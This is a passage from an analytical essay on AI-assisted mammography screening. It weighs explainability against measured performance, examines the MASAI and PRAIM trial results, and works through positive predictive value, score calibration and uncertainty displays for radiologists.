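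Lim and colleagues call transparency one consideration among several and don't claim that it is necessary. They accept that a hospital might give more weight to accuracy, and they count an explanation as transparent only if it closely matches what the model did. Few heat maps have passed such a test, so the argument supports developing faithful explanations more than buying the ones now available.

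*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* sets a lower standard. It argues that even an approximate explanation can help clinicians understand how a system behaves, be more accurate when they work with it, and justify their decisions. The Milan experiment, in which heat maps halved two kinds of error, is some evidence for the gain in accuracy. The claim about justification is harder to accept, because if the map is unfaithful, a radiologist might justify a recall by pointing to tissue that did not affect the score.

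*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* also defends interpretable systems on the ground that clinicians may prefer them to more accurate opaque ones, and argues that designers should take this into account. It is responding to some critics who call it a "lethal prejudice" to favour interpretable systems even when they are less accurate. Clinicians' preferences matter because a correct mark helps a patient only if the radiologist acts on it. Suppose an opaque detector marks 30 cancers that radiologists had overlooked, and they act on 15 of the marks. If an interpretable detector marked only 25 but the radiologists acted on 20, it would help more women.

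Whether radiologists would behave this way is uncertain. Most radiologists in Ketabi's survey thought they could use an unexplained model that performed well. But the Stockholm panels seldom acted when only the AI had flagged a mammogram, though distrust may not have been the main reason.

Blackman finds the case against opaque systems compelling when they act autonomously, but not when they assist a clinician. A radiologist who reads the mammogram herself can treat an unexplained mark as one more piece of evidence. If software clears a mammogram on its own, no radiologist is there to consider its reasons, so an explanation could only help afterwards. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* notes that it might still be valuable then, because someone has to work out why the software missed a cancer before they can assign responsibility or correct the fault.

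### Colleagues who cannot say how they know

Radiologists are partly opaque too. An experienced reader may sense that a patch is abnormal before she can say why, and sometimes she never can. Lim and colleagues accept that much medical skill is like this, and mention the theory that expert intuition is a form of pattern recognition. If screening programmes accept these judgements from a reader with a good record, it seems inconsistent to require explanations from software with a better record.

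The usual reply is that the radiologist can question a colleague. If the colleague had circled the asymmetry, she could ask whether its edge or its density worried him, and whether it would still worry him if it had been there three years ago. He might point out a line she had missed, or look again and change his mind.

This reply is weaker if it assumes that his answers reveal why he circled the spot, because he may be wrong about his own reasons, like the doctor in Søgaard's example. But his answers can still help, because they are also claims about the breast. If he says that the edge is ragged, the radiologist can magnify the image and look.

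A second program could in principle supply such claims about a detector's mark. Lim and colleagues compare a program that justifies another model's decisions to a gifted speaker whom a doctor hires to defend everything she does. The speaker can make any decision sound right, so a patient learns nothing from a convincing defence. A good colleague is more useful because he sometimes admits that he can't defend his mark.

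Lim and colleagues agree that a program that could point out the detector's mistakes would be valuable, but they wonder why a hospital wouldn't use that program as the detector instead. One possible answer is that a program could be good at describing a faint patch but poor at finding it.

### What MASAI and PRAIM measured

The strongest evidence for relying on performance comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to the usual reading by two radiologists without it. After excluding 19 women, they analysed 53,043 screened with AI and 52,872 screened without it (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography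 Screening*).

The software was Transpara 1.7 (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). The researchers used it to decide whether one or two radiologists would read each examination and to help the radiologists detect cancers.

The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of the interval was below 1.20, so the result met the 20% margin the researchers had set for concluding that AI was no worse. But the interval includes 1, so the trial does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) nevertheless attributes a 12% reduction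 to AI-assisted screening.

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* summarises earlier results from the trial, in which reading work was 44% lower and 29% more cancers were detected with AI.

Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found. It rises if screening finds more cancers or if fewer appear between rounds (interval cancers). The published rates imply about 338 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers with AI, compared with 262 and 93 without it. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 338 / (338 + 93), or 78%. Most of the gain therefore comes from the extra cancers found at screening, some of which might never have harmed the women. This worry is less serious because the gain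 was in invasive cancers, not in those still in situ.

PRAIM, a German study, was larger but did not assign women at random. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the study, which followed screening at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Two radiologists read each examination, and each chose whether to use a viewer with Vara's AI. Eisemann and colleagues compared women for whom at least one radiologist used the viewer with women for whom neither did.

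| | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Randomised trial | Observational study |
| Women screened with AI | 53,043 | 260,739 |
| Women screened without AI | 52,872 | 201,079 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000, with and without AI | 6.4 and 5.0 (calculated) | 6.7 and 5.7 (adjusted) |
| False alarms | Specificity of 98.5% in both groups | 37.4 and 38.3 recalls per 1,000 (adjusted) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000, with and without AI | 1.55 and 1.76 | Follow-up planned |

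The adjustment in PRAIM matters a great deal. Before it, the AI group had 6.4 cancers detected and 44.5 recalls per 1,000, compared with 6.0 and 38.4 in the control group. Some radiologists had used the AI viewer for examinations the software had already labelled normal and switched to their usual viewer for the rest.

To correct for this, Eisemann and colleagues estimated the chance *e* that an examination would be in the AI group, given its readers and the software's label. They gave each examination in the AI group a weight of 1 − *e* and each of the others a weight of *e*. Suppose a pair of radiologists had 1,000 examinations that the software labelled normal and used AI for 900 of them, so that *e* was 0.9. The 900 would count as 900 × 0.1 = 90 examinations and the other 100 as 100 × 0.9 = 90, so this kind of examination would carry equal weight in both groups.

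The weights can only balance the factors that the researchers included. As a check, they ran a placebo analysis in which AI should have made no difference. It produced a difference of 0.8%, which they took to mean no bias remained. But the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a substantial bias was still possible. Some of the researchers were Vara employees, and the company updated the software ten times during the study. Of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women, about 0.6 was in situ, so cancers that would never have caused harm may make up more of the gain than in MASAI.

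PRAIM is therefore weaker evidence than MASAI that AI caused the improvement, though it covers more hospitals and makes of X-ray machine. In both studies, the software gave radiologists scores, labels or marked locations, but not its reasons. The results are good evidence that a screening programme can benefit from such software.

### From a whole programme to one mark

A hospital could reasonably use these results to justify buying the software, but they are much less useful to the radiologist deciding whether to recall the woman with the asymmetry. Both studies tested software together with radiologists who were free to overrule it. If the radiologists had followed every mark, the results would have been different, so the results are not a reason to follow any particular mark.

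PRAIM also recorded what happened when a radiologist using the AI viewer cleared an examination that the software rated as highly suspicious. The viewer displayed a warning and marked the suspicious region, and the radiologist could then accept or reject the warning.

| What happened | Examinations |
|---|---|
| The viewer displayed a warning | 2,233 |
| The radiologist accepted it | 1,077 |
| The woman was then recalled | 541 |
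| She had cancer | 204 |

About 9% of the displayed warnings and 19% of the accepted ones therefore led to a cancer diagnosis. Radiologists seem to have taken the warnings seriously, spending a median of 99 seconds on highly suspicious examinations, compared with 30 seconds on those where the software made no confident prediction.

Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 warnings, and Eisemann and colleagues do not yet know how many of those women had cancer. If 2% did, they dismissed about 23 cancers. If none did, the radiologists were very good at recognising false alarms without an explanation. The researchers also state that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, which is probably too strong because the second radiologist might have caught some.

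Performance figures can also hide misplaced marks, as they did with Lunit's software. In the British study of past mammograms, Google's system flagged 25% of the women who later developed interval cancers. It marked the correct breast in 88% of these cases but the lesion itself in only 58%.

### How many flagged women have cancer

The most useful performance figure for a radiologist looking at a mark is its *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of flagged women who have cancer. It depends on the software's sensitivity, its false positive rate (the share of healthy women it flags) and how common cancer is:

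PPV = (sensitivity × cancer rate) / (sensitivity × cancer rate + false positive rate × (1 − cancer rate))

Suppose 1,000 women attend screening and six have cancer. The software catches 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 6% of healthy women.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5.4 | 59.6 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 0.6 | 934.4 | 935 |
| Total | 6 | 994 | 1,000 |

The software raises about five true alarms and 60 false ones, so about 8% of the flagged women have cancer. Someone who heard only that the software catches 90% of cancers might guess a much higher figure. False alarms outnumber true ones because there are 166 healthy women for every woman with cancer.

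The assumed cancer rate is realistic. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* gives rates of 0.64% to 0.71% in studies that counted only cancers found at screening, and up to 1.22% in those that also counted interval cancers. At a rate of 1.2%, the same software would have a PPV of about 15%.

A flag that is right about 8% of the time can still be worth investigating, since most recalls turn out to be false alarms. In PRAIM, radiologists working without AI found cancer in about 15% of the women they recalled, after adjustment. But 8% is low enough that a radiologist who sees nothing at the marked spot has reason to hesitate.

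### What a calibrated score would add

The 8% figure does not distinguish a score just above the threshold from one near the maximum. A *calibrated* score would, because it matches the actual frequency of cancer, so that 8% of the women given a score of 8% have the disease. The table divides the flagged women into three invented groups, for 10,000 women screened instead of 1,000.

| Score | Women flagged | Women with cancer | Chance of cancer |
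|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the threshold | 400 | 6 | 1.5% |
| Intermediate | 200 | 16 | 8% |
| Near the maximum | 50 | 32 | 64% |
| All flagged women | 650 | 54 | 8.3% |

A radiologist who sees nothing at the marked spot might reasonably send a woman home if her chance of cancer is 1.5%, but would be foolish to do so if it is 64%. The radiologist can't tell what that chance is from the score of 85 on the asymmetry.

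The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a good AUC doesn't guarantee calibration. If every score were halved, the AUC would stay the same and the probabilities would all be wrong. Google's system had an AUC of 0.98 both on past mammograms and in live screening. Yet with its first live threshold, it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one British service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The researchers found that its scores were not perfectly calibrated as probabilities and suggested adding a separate calibration model.

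A change in the cancer rate is one of the easier problems to correct. The *odds* of cancer are the chance of having it divided by the chance of not having it, and

new odds = old odds × (odds of cancer in screening / odds of cancer in the test set)

Suppose a manufacturer calibrated its software on a test set in which half the women had cancer, and the software gives a woman an 80% chance of cancer, which is odds of 4. The overall odds of cancer were 1 in the test set but are 6/994, or about 0.006, in screening. Her odds in screening are therefore 4 × 0.006 = 0.024, a chance of about 2.4%. This calculation assumes that cancers and healthy breasts look the same in both groups of women. A new X-ray machine would break that assumption, and the hospital would then need local results to recalibrate the score.

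Even a well-calibrated score is an average over different kinds of finding. Suppose 50 of the 200 women in the intermediate group had a faint asymmetry, and one of those 50 had cancer, as did 15 of the other 150. The score of 8% would be correct for the group as a whole, but the chance of cancer would be 2% for women with an asymmetry and 10% for the rest.

The radiologist also needs to combine the score with what else she knows. Suppose the software gives a woman an 8% chance of cancer, but her earlier mammograms show that the patch has not changed in three years. Suppose a patch like this is five times as likely to stay unchanged in a healthy woman as in a woman with cancer. If the software used only the new images, the radiologist should divide the odds by five, which lowers the chance to about 1.7%. If the software also used the earlier mammograms, its 8% might already include this evidence,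 in which case dividing by five would count it twice.

She can't tell which calculation is right unless she knows what the score was based on, so an explanation can be useful even to someone who cares only about accurate probabilities.

### Displays of uncertainty

Software can also indicate how far a radiologist should rely on its score. One common method is to train several copies of a network from different starting points and compare their outputs. Suppose five copies give one mammogram probabilities of 0.78, 0.79, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82, and another 0.10, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. The average is 0.80 both times, but one copy's probability for the second mammogram is far below the others, which is a reason to treat that result with caution.

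*Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a display of this general kind, which Manisha Bahl of Harvard Medical School presented at the December 2026 conference of the Radiological Society of North America. The display sorts examinations into three zones. Positive AI results are reliable in the "rule-in" zone, and negative results are reliable in the "rule-out" zone. In the uncertain zone, radiologists are advised to rely on their own assessment.

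| | Unassisted reading | Standard AI | AI with the three zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95% |
| Negative predictive value | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

(The summary above Hall's article gives the last sensitivity as 93%.)

The negative predictive value is the share of cleared women who are free of cancer. For unassisted reading it was 66.4%, so about one in three of the women cleared had cancer. In ordinary screening, far fewer than one in 100 cleared women have cancer, so the test images must have included an unusually high proportion of cancers. The gains may be much smaller in practice.

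Bahl reported no statistically significant differences in specificity, positive predictive value or AUC. The study was small, so the zones may have done no harm, or there may have been too few cases or readers to detect any harm. These are conference results, and Bahl called for larger reader studies and tests in varied screening populations.

PRAIM offers more evidence for a related design. Vara's software labelled about 57% of examinations normal and 1.5% highly suspicious, and made no prediction about the rest because its confidence was too low. Radiologists did well with this design, though the study cannot separate the effects of leaving out uncertain predictions and of the warnings.

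A display of uncertainty can fail when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong result. Five copies of a network trained on the same mammograms may all learn the same shortcut and produce the same wrong result on images from a hospital's new machine. Labelling that result reliable could then make automation bias worse. The hospital can guard against this by testing the display on its own images and counting how many of the results labelled reliable were wrong.

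If the score of 85 fell in the uncertain zone, the radiologist would rely on her own judgement, and she had been ready to return the woman to routine screening. If it fell in the rule-in zone, she would have a better reason to recall the woman.
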